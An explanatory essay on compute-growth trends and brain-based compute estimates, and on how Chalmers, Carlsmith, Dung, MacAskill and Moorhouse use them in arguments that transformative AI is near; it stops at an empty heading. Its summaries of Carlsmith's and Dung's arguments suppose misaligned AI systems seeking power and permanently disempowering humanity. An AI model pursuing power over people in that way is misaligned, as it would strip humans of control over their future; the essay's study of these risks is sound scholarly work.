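# Computing-power trends and brain comparisons in philosophers' arguments that transformative AI is near

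## How can computing power tell us anything about when powerful AI will arrive?

To forecast AI from computing power, forecasters estimate how much calculation it would take to produce a machine of a given ability, and then the year when developers could pay for that much. Technologists have made such forecasts since the 1990s, and some philosophers now use them in arguments that AI may disempower humanity by 2100, leaving people permanently unable to decide their own future. Showing that a powerful enough machine would be dangerous does not show that it could be built by 2100 rather than, say, 2600. These arguments therefore also need the near-term premise, the claim that people can build sufficiently powerful AI by the stated date. Computing power is one of the few quantitative supports for that premise.

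In an interview that Daniel Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a simple early approach to forecasting that she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated how much calculation the human brain performs, followed the falling price of computing power, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. Such forecasts tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that they left out most of the expense. Someone who owns a computer able to run the brain's program still has to search for that program, and in present-day AI that search is training.

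### Training and its units

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, and these strengths make up most of the model's parameters. The parameters start out random. Developers feed in an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and compare the network's output with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats with the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training involves billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

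All of this is arithmetic, so one can count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication. As Cotra (2020) explains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report behind much of the later discussion, a simple network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time an input passes through. A simple network with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per pass, not counting the arithmetic needed to adjust the parameters. Larger models need more arithmetic per example, and more data means more examples. Training compute is the total FLOP across the whole process.

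FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse, and doing so causes serious errors in comparisons with the brain, because an estimate of the brain's processing power is a speed while a training requirement is an amount. To convert between them, a forecaster must also estimate how long the training lasts.

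Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. For most of the past decade, AI improved mainly because developers paid for larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation when the model is used. Reasoning models, for example, generate intermediate steps before answering, which lets them solve harder problems. A forecast based only on training compute therefore leaves out part of this recent progress.

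The quantities are so large that people mostly compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of July 2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between three and four orders of magnitude more.

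Growth rates convert in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. To express a yearly factor in orders of magnitude per decade, take its base-10 logarithm and multiply by ten:

log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and 0.70 × 10 = 7 orders of magnitude a decade.

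That is a ten-million-fold increase. Epoch AI's longer series, which begins in 2010 and covers AI models more broadly, shows growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, or about 6.4 orders of magnitude a decade. The small difference between the two yearly rates compounds, so after ten years the first yields about three and a half times as much compute as the second.

Besides using better hardware and spending more money, researchers find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 appeared, performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Effective compute combines both kinds of improvement by multiplying physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference year. If current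 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the physical compute in notable frontier training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, which would add up to more than eleven orders of magnitude in a decade if both trends held.

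The multiplication assumes that the gain from better methods is the same at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against that. The measured gain depends heavily on how much compute the model uses and which older method serves as the baseline. In the study's extrapolation for 2017 to 2023, two innovations account for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind most current models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales. If that is right, some of the progress that seems to come from methods alone is a by-product of larger training runs, and would slow down if the runs stopped growing.

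### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra quantifies this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, reaching 20 to 30 percent a year, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Filan that the definition deliberately specifies only the effect, so the AI could be one program or many, with or without feelings. She conceded that this makes the definition less concrete.

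Other authors define transformative AI somewhat differently. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and concentrates on systems that could automate the work behind scientific and technological advance. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes a stricter definition to him, on which the transition must match the agricultural or industrial revolution and also happen much faster. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists further definitions, including one that requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. An economy could reach that point gradually, without ever growing at close to 20 percent a year.

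Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities, which is close to the definition Bengio and colleagues use. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a higher standard, though for a somewhat vaguer range of tasks. They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work, including learning new skills.

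A predicted date for one kind of powerful AI is not automatically a date for another. An AGI that never left the laboratory might transform nothing, and Cotra thinks that a model somewhat less capable overall than a human could be transformative if people ran enough copies of it. A philosopher who worries about disempowerment wants to predict something else, the arrival of AI that would succeed in overpowering humanity if it tried.

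### The argument in four steps

Cotra does not forecast the arrival of transformative AI directly. She asks when an AI project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, and uses that year as a stand-in. Astral Codex Ten puts the idea more bluntly: find out how fast compute is growing and how much AGI needs, and the date follows by "simple division". As support for a near-term premise, the reasoning runs like this:

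1. By year Y, developers will have an amount of compute X available for one training run.
2. X is enough to train AI of kind K.
3. If developers can train AI of kind K, they can build it by about Y.
4. So AI of kind K is possible by about Y.

Step 1 is the affordability premise and step 2 is the sufficiency premise, and they need different evidence. Trends in chip prices, spending and the size of the largest training runs bear on affordability because they show how much computing power developers have been able to buy. Even a very long record of these trends cannot show whether that computing power is enough to produce powerful AI.

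Philosophers use scaling laws and brain comparisons to argue that a certain amount of computing power would be enough for general intelligence. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or its training compute. It can support the expectation that more compute will keep improving models, but it doesn't show how much compute general intelligence requires. Brain comparisons are meant to estimate that amount. Humans have general intelligence, and their brains run on a finite amount of computation, so perhaps that amount, or the amount evolution used to produce human intelligence, indicates how much is enough. Forecasters call such an estimate a biological anchor.

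According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, it is relatively straightforward to estimate how much computation people will be able to afford, but much trickier to estimate how much a transformative model needs. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the amount needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in X, the compute needed for transformative AI, shifts the predicted date by relatively few years. The time remaining is the gap between current compute and X in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. If X were 10³⁰ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gap from Grok 4 would be 3.3 orders of magnitude, which would take a little under five years to close at 0.7 a year. If X were a thousand times larger, the date would slip by only about four more years. Estimates of X that span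 22 orders of magnitude give dates that span 31 years. An author who predicts transformative AI by 2100 can therefore be badly wrong about X and still be right about the century.

This forecast depends on how fast computing power grows. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has improved by only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023. If budgets and methods stayed the same and cheaper chips were the only source of growth, crossing the same range of 22 orders of magnitude would take about 130 years, and we could no longer be confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2100.

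A reader can also accept one premise and reject the other. The objection Karnofsky hears most often from people who think the forecast is too aggressive is that trial-and-error training will never teach a machine everything a human can learn, no matter how large the model or how long the training. Someone who believes this can accept every trend in step 1 and still reject the forecast, because they think no X is enough. Someone else may accept the brain's computation as a good guide to X but doubt that anyone will keep paying for such large training runs.

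Algorithmic progress could be counted under either premise. Cotra bases X on the methods of 2020 and counts later improvements under the affordability premise, as though compute had become cheaper. An author could instead lower X each year and count only physical compute. Making both adjustments counts the same progress twice, which is an easy mistake when taking a growth rate from one source and a threshold from another.

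Step 3 covers everything training needs besides compute, including researchers, experiments and suitable data. Karnofsky thinks the hardest part may be setting up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the task that matters, such as doing original science. Cotra likewise says that transformative AI might arrive later than her affordability date because of the need for data and training environments. She adds that it might also arrive sooner, because several specialised models could together transform the economy before any single model could do so alone.

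Epoch AI's summary gives two reasons for focusing on compute. The stronger one is that many recently successful methods had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more compute, which is evidence that a shortage of compute had been holding them back. The other is that compute is easy to measure, whereas data and algorithms have no standard units. This makes compute convenient for forecasters but isn't evidence that it will remain the bottleneck.

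Even if all three premises hold, step 4 shows only that such AI is possible by about Y. The other premises of a philosopher's argument address whether anyone will choose to build it and what it would do once built.

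## Which philosophers use these forecasts, and what do they take from them?

Philosophers who argue that powerful AI is near differ in how much they use the forecasts. Joseph Carlsmith and William MacAskill quote the probabilities from Cotra's model. Leonard Dung takes only her projection of how much compute developers will be able to afford, and argues on other grounds that this will be enough. In later work with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill relies on measured growth rates instead of a predicted date. David Chalmers, writing ten years before Cotra, thought computing power was a poor guide to when AI would arrive. His argument is a useful baseline because it shows how much a philosopher can argue without compute forecasts.

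### Chalmers: centuries, with no help from hardware

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that machines will far surpass human intelligence once they can design their own successors. The philosopher David Thorstad lists him, with Nick Bostrom, among those who have defended this "singularity hypothesis" at length. The argument runs:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
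2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades, there will be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence within centuries, give or take.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision to stop the research.

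Compute forecasts support none of these steps. Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced intelligence once and that an artificial process might imitate evolution. In a later reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

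Eliezer Yudkowsky used hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers replied that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide here". He thought the history of AI showed that the main bottleneck was software, since researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

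Chalmers offers no calculation for that last figure, and his argument from brain simulation doesn't provide one. In the reply, he expects scientists to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He then allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants" estimates and admits that he was relying on the long time frame to make his premises plausible. Anyone who wants to argue for 2100 rather than "within centuries" therefore needs further evidence, and later authors used compute forecasts for this purpose.

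The history of deep learning offers evidence both for and against his diagnosis. Epoch AI points to old methods that took off once researchers had more compute, which counts against it. But a developer in 2010 could not have trained a transformer with any amount of hardware, because nobody had invented it yet.

Chalmers also describes a related argument, about what happens once human-level AI exists, in which growing computing power does play a role. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI does the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. Chalmers notes that physical limits would end the process, and he keeps this "speed explosion" separate from his main argument. Because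 it assumes that human-level AI already exists, it can't help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

### Carlsmith: a probability taken from the model

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers would live to see whether his claims came true. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they are strategically aware: they understand what gaining or losing power over people would do for those plans. By 2070, according to the argument:

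1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. *(Compute evidence enters here.)*
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
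5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, which means that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true, about 5 percent.

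Carlsmith spends little time on the 65 percent for premise 1. He mentions several investigations by Open Philanthropy, where he and Cotra both worked, and then lists what he calls "a few quick data points". Cotra's model gives more than 65 percent for transformative AI by 2070. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a median probability of 54 percent to machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. In a survey of AI experts, the median expert gave more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on how the question was worded, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the answers were 3 and 10 percent. Carlsmith calls the experts' views notably inconsistent and advises against giving the exact numbers much weight.

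Carlsmith thus treats the compute forecast much like the survey, as one more opinion about the date. He doesn't argue for the brain comparison or the spending projections in Cotra's model, so a reader who doubts them has to go to her report. The three sources also may not be independent. The survey came first, but Metaculus users in April 2021 could already read Cotra's draft.

The figures also describe different things. A model could be transformative without pursuing objectives or understanding power, and an APS system doesn't have to speed up economic growth tenfold. Carlsmith deliberately sets the capability bar below AGI and admits that this includes some systems that might not be very threatening. The lower bar makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but Cotra's 65 percent still isn't an estimate of its probability.

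The exact figure matters less than one might expect, because the overall risk is only proportional to it. Carlsmith thinks a person who gave the timing premise a probability below 10 percent would be "weirdly confident". At 10 percent, the overall risk would fall from 5 percent to a little under 1 percent. If the premise were certain, the risk would be about 8 percent, the product of the other five premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Shorter timelines alone can't explain that, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other premises.

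He also says that his main arguments don't depend on when APS systems arrive. The compute evidence supports the claim that the risk is near, not that it exists.

### MacAskill in 2022: the whole model

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* uses more of Cotra's work, in support of a conclusion that doesn't depend on AI turning against people. In outline, its fourth chapter argues:

1. AGI could allow people, or AI systems themselves, to fix the values that govern the world for an extremely long time. MacAskill calls this value lock-in.
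2. There is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within decades. *(Compute evidence enters here.)*
3. So the values that prevail in the coming decades may last for an extremely long time, and it matters now which values those are.

What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* give the technical support for the second premise. They begin with evidence from solar power that extrapolating trends can work. A study of 2,905 projections from energy models found that, on average, they had the cost of solar systems falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and all had it falling by less than 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, which adds up to a drop of about four-fifths over the decade, rather than the quarter implied by the average projection. Simple extrapolations of the past trend were much more accurate than the models.

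DeepMind has said that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, was a decade ahead of its time when it beat a leading professional in 2016. In an earlier note, MacAskill says he thinks this may be exaggerated, because Go programs had been improving steadily and, by simple extrapolation, would have beaten the best humans within a few years of that date.

These are good examples of experts underrating a steady trend, but there are only two, and MacAskill chose them knowing how they turned out. The solar power example is also relevant only to the affordability premise.

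MacAskill relies on the biological anchors to support the sufficiency premise. He reports Cotra's best guess of a 50 percent chance by about 2050, and adds Karnofsky's comparison of the sizes of AI models and brains. When the book came out, the largest models were sometimes as big as insect brains, had only just come close to mouse brains, and were less than 1 percent of the size of human brains. Karnofsky expected models roughly the size of human brains in the following decade or so. MacAskill also notes that even if the right anchor is the most demanding one, the computation that evolution used, Cotra's best guess gives a slightly more than 50 percent chance of enough computing power by 2100.

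Cotra forecasts transformative AI, but MacAskill's argument is about AGI, so he has to connect the two, which Carlsmith does not do. MacAskill thinks AGI would be enough to cause growth on the scale Cotra has in mind, and that a transformative model would either lead to AGI very quickly or have similar consequences, including value lock-in. The second claim matters more here, because Cotra's date is useful to MacAskill only if transformative AI brings the risk of lock-in. He states this claim as a belief and does not argue for it in the note.

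His most careful point is about what the 50 percent means. For any one anchor, the true requirement might be higher or lower than estimated, and the model represents this uncertainty as a spread of probabilities. But other inputs are single numbers that Cotra had to choose, such as the 10 percent weight she gives to the evolution anchor. Someone who chose differently would get a different answer from the same model. To show how different, MacAskill reports her alternative settings:

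| Cotra's assumptions, as MacAskill reports them | Year by which the chance reaches 50 percent | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2040 | 35–45 percent |
| Best guess | about 2050 | about 12–17 percent |
| Conservative | 2090 | 2–4 percent |

All three settings give at least an even chance of transformative AI by 2100, but their probabilities for 2036 differ by a factor of about ten or more. The model therefore supports "this century" more consistently than "in the next fifteen years", and an author who cites only the middle row hides that difference.

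In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill supplements the argument from compute with a survey and a separate estimate by Tom Davidson. The survey went to 1,634 machine-learning researchers, of whom 352 answered. Davidson puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 8 percent, within a range from 1 to 18 percent. His central figure is lower than Cotra's best guess for the same year but higher than her conservative one.

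### Dung: enough compute to buy, with no figure for enough

Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) aims at a stronger conclusion than Carlsmith's and sets a later deadline:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity. *(Compute evidence enters here.)*
2. If they are able to build such AI by then, they will. *(Compute evidence also enters here.)*
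3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it won't try to do what its designers want.
4. If so, some of this misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. He uses "able" similarly in the first premise, where people are able to build a system if it would exist given enough effort to build it and too little effort to stop it. The first premise is therefore about technical feasibility, and the second covers motives.

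Dung doesn't think that disempowerment would take superintelligence. Some AI that surpassed people only in a few areas, such as military strategy or persuasion, could be enough. But his argument about dates concerns AGI, which he defines as AI superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. He supports the first premise as follows:

- (a) Making current transformer models larger, perhaps with moderate adjustments, is enough to produce AGI.
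- (b) If that is so, developers will be able to make them large enough before 2100.
- (c) AGI would be capable of disempowering humanity.

Dung's first piece of evidence for step (a), a sufficiency premise, is the scaling laws, which show language models improving smoothly with scale. He notes that these laws cover only how well a model predicts the next piece of text, not its other abilities. He adds that scores on virtually all interesting benchmarks have risen greatly with scale, and that larger models have gained new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. He says nobody has identified an important capacity that fails to improve with scale. He also judges that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was much further ahead of GPT-1 than it was behind human-level reasoning, so it would be quite a coincidence if progress stopped in the short distance left.

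The coincidence argument assumes that GPT-1, GPT-4 and a human fit on a single line, so that the distances between them can be compared. Dung bases this on real-world usefulness and benchmark results. A critic who thinks that language models lack some ingredient of intelligence would say that the line doesn't lead to human intelligence. Dung lists several candidates, including causal understanding, a body, and the ability to learn from limited data. He answers that existing models have some version of most of these, and that critics now need to explain exactly what is missing and why more scale won't supply it.

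For step (b), the affordability premise, he uses Cotra's projection that the compute available for the largest training runs will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100, as computing gets cheaper and a growing economy spends more on AI. He leaves out the anchors, so he gives no estimate of how much compute AGI requires.

Dung's argument doesn't rely on comparing computers with brains, so objections to that comparison don't affect it. But he has no threshold for how much computing power AGI would need. Even if scaling would eventually produce AGI, a ten-billion-fold increase might not be enough. Dung calls the coming increase "astronomical" but leaves the reader to judge whether it would suffice.

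The projection is modest as a claim about the supply of computing power. Ten orders of magnitude over 75 years is 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, or annual growth of about 36 percent. At the recent pace of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, developers would achieve the same increase in about 14 years. Dung's argument therefore allows for a severe slowdown, as long as growth doesn't stop.

Cheaper computing also matters later in Dung's argument. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running it, so Dung expects that whoever can train a powerful AI will have enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which makes disempowerment easier. And as computing gets cheaper and ideas spread, many companies and states, and eventually ordinary citizens, will be able to build AGI. This is one of his two main reasons for premise 2; the other is the commercial and military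 rewards. It also supports premise 3, because with so many builders, only one has to get it wrong. Without the long-run fall in computing costs, three of the five premises would be weaker.

Dung calls the argument for the first premise tentative. If scaling isn't enough, he says, some other breakthrough might be, and there is time for one because more years remain until 2100 than have passed since 1956, the conventional start of AI research. He accepts that a nuclear war or a similar disaster could halt progress and tells readers to lower their confidence accordingly. He grants that technological forecasting is very hard but points out that this should also stop people from being very sure that AGI won't arrive. This fallback argument can keep the probability of premise 1 from being tiny, but it gives no reason to think that the premise is more likely true than false. Dung needs the scaling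 argument for that.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse: growth rates instead of a date

MacAskill's next treatment of the subject barely uses the anchors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
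2. The research effort that AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. *(Compute evidence enters here.)*
3. AI research effort will probably match that of humans within two decades.
4. After that it will go on growing very fast, even if current trends slow down. *(Compute evidence enters here.)*
5. So total research effort will rise enough to produce a century of progress in a decade.

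To get the 25, they combine several trends:

| What is growing | Factor per year | Main basis | Part of the 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 4.5 | Record of large training runs since 2010 | Yes, indirectly |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 | Falling compute needed for a fixed performance | Yes, indirectly |
| Improvements after initial training | 3 | Informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic | No |
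| Compute for running models | 2.5 | Installed chips and AI companies' revenue | Yes |

The first two rows give the growth in effective compute, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as tenfold a year. They assume that developers use all this progress to run models of a fixed ability on less compute, so the same hardware runs ten times as many copies each year. The hardware for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies grows 25-fold (10 × 2.5). That is growth of 2,400 percent a year, compared with 4 percent for human research effort, so they claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster. Counting improvements made after initial training would raise the 25-fold figure to 75-fold.

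The weakest step in the calculation is the one from better training to more efficient running. The main text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability. But according to a footnote, a model with half as many parameters takes half as much compute to run and also needs only half as much training data, so training it takes a quarter of the compute. On that reasoning, a tenfold gain in training makes running a model only about 3.2 times as efficient (the square root of ten), and the total is about 8 instead of 25.

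Prices give the tenfold figure some direct support. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better-scoring model cost about $0.04. But cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so this evidence may overstate the gain from more efficient models. The input figures are also uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent confidence interval for the yearly growth of training compute ran from 1.5 to 11.8.

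None of this is enough to support scepticism about the fifth step. Eightfold growth would still be more than 170 times as fast as the growth of human research. The current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise 600-fold over those ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and other gains slow down, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

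But these growth rates matter only after AI has caught up with human researchers. A quantity that grows 25-fold a year can still be negligible, and adding more systems that can't do research doesn't produce any research. The claim that transformative AI is near therefore depends on the third premise, and the evidence for that premise comes mostly from benchmarks.

On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. By early 2025, the best systems also beat all but the top competitive programmers and resolved more than 70 percent of the real software problems in a standard test. They matched specialists on machine-learning tasks with time limits of up to about four hours. The length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated this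 trend "naively," as they put it, and calculated that models were three to six years away from completing tasks that take an expert a month.

They concede that real research involves choosing between directions, working with other teams and waiting days for results, none of which these tests measure. They link the benchmarks to compute by comparing generations of models. GPT-4 was trained with about a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which could barely answer simple questions. They expect at least one more leap of that size before power supplies and other limits get in the way, and think it "fairly likely" that the result would surpass the best human researchers. This is a sufficiency premise like Dung's, but it specifies a quantity, roughly six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. They take that quantity from the size of the previous leap, and their evidence that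 a second leap would reach the level of human researchers is how impressive the first one was.

The wording has since softened. One version put AI matching the best human researchers "within the coming years", while the current web text has "the coming decade or two". It adds that scaling might very plausibly start to produce much weaker results, and that returns from the initial stage of training already seem to be diminishing faster than before.

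In their only comparison with the brain, MacAskill and Moorhouse state that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, measured by the computation that a brain performs by adulthood. They use the comparison, unusually, to judge how far AI could improve. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement might speed up the next. They call this process a software feedback loop and give it roughly even odds. How far the loop could run depends on how inefficient current methods are, and a large gap between machines and brains suggests plenty of room for improvement. They suspect that AI could become even more efficient than the brain, partly because human brains see far less data in a lifetime than would be ideal for their size.

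The figure of 100,000 comes from dividing the projected training compute of a future "GPT-6", 10²⁹ FLOP, by Cotra's estimate that a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in growing up. It assumes that this future model would be as capable as a human. The web version now introduces the claim with "on some ways of measuring". Using the same 10²⁴ FLOP as a biological anchor would have the surprising implication that GPT-4's training run had already used about twenty times the compute needed for human-level AI.

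## Does past growth in training compute justify expecting more of it?

Carlsmith, MacAskill and Dung all rely, directly or through Cotra, on developers being able to buy far more computing power than they do now. The main evidence for this is that training compute has grown rapidly since 2010. Most of this growth came from companies spending more each year, so whether it continues depends on investment and electricity supply as well as technology.

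### Where the numbers come from

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Most of the published trends come from one organisation's database, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff fill the gaps. If they know a network's design and how much data it learned from, they count the operations. For a language model that reads its training data once, the count is roughly

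training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data.

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter for each pass through the network, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a top speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 percent of the top speed, because of delays in memory and in the network between chips. At 30 percent, the total is

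2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

For recent commercial models, both methods involve guesswork. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, starts from company remarks that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate for GPT-4 uses secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run, and Epoch AI labels it "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be 31 times higher or lower. At recent rates, training compute grows by a factor of 31 in about two years, so errors of this size matter much less for a fifteen-year trend than for a comparison between two rival models.

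Researchers estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when they have little other information. Epoch AI advises leaving those estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

### How fast compute has grown, and why

In 2024, Epoch AI measured the growth of training compute in several ways. It classed models as "notable" if they were highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best on a recognised test, and as "frontier" if they were among the ten largest when they came out.

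| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude gained if this lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 6.1 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 7.2 |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 6.2 |
| Frontier models, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 5.2 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 9.8 |
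| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 7.0 |

The two AlphaGo programs used most of their compute to simulate games of Go, and they were so large for their time that they make later growth look slow. Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Epoch AI recommended growth of four- to fivefold a year as a summary and a starting point for forecasts, before allowing for bottlenecks. Its current estimate is fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

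As a check, Epoch AI projected four- to fivefold annual growth forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. The projection for March 2023 was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023 it was 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵. But this test was partly circular, because the growth rate came from data that included those models. A forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data would have found annual growth rates between about threefold and sevenfold, which give predictions for December 2023 that differ by a factor of 16.

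Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it appeared in July 2025, more than a year after the analysis. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra's level would put the largest run at about 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range.

Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of at least 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run. This may only be because labs kept larger runs secret. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You cautions that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. The fivefold annual growth rate is therefore much better established for 2020 to 2025 than for 2026.

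The growth has three physical causes. According to Epoch AI, since 2018 the number of chips per training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of a run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

For forecasting, it helps to separate growth in spending from growth in the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate, although the two figures cover somewhat different periods. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the growth comes from larger budgets and a quarter from cheaper computation.

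### The limits

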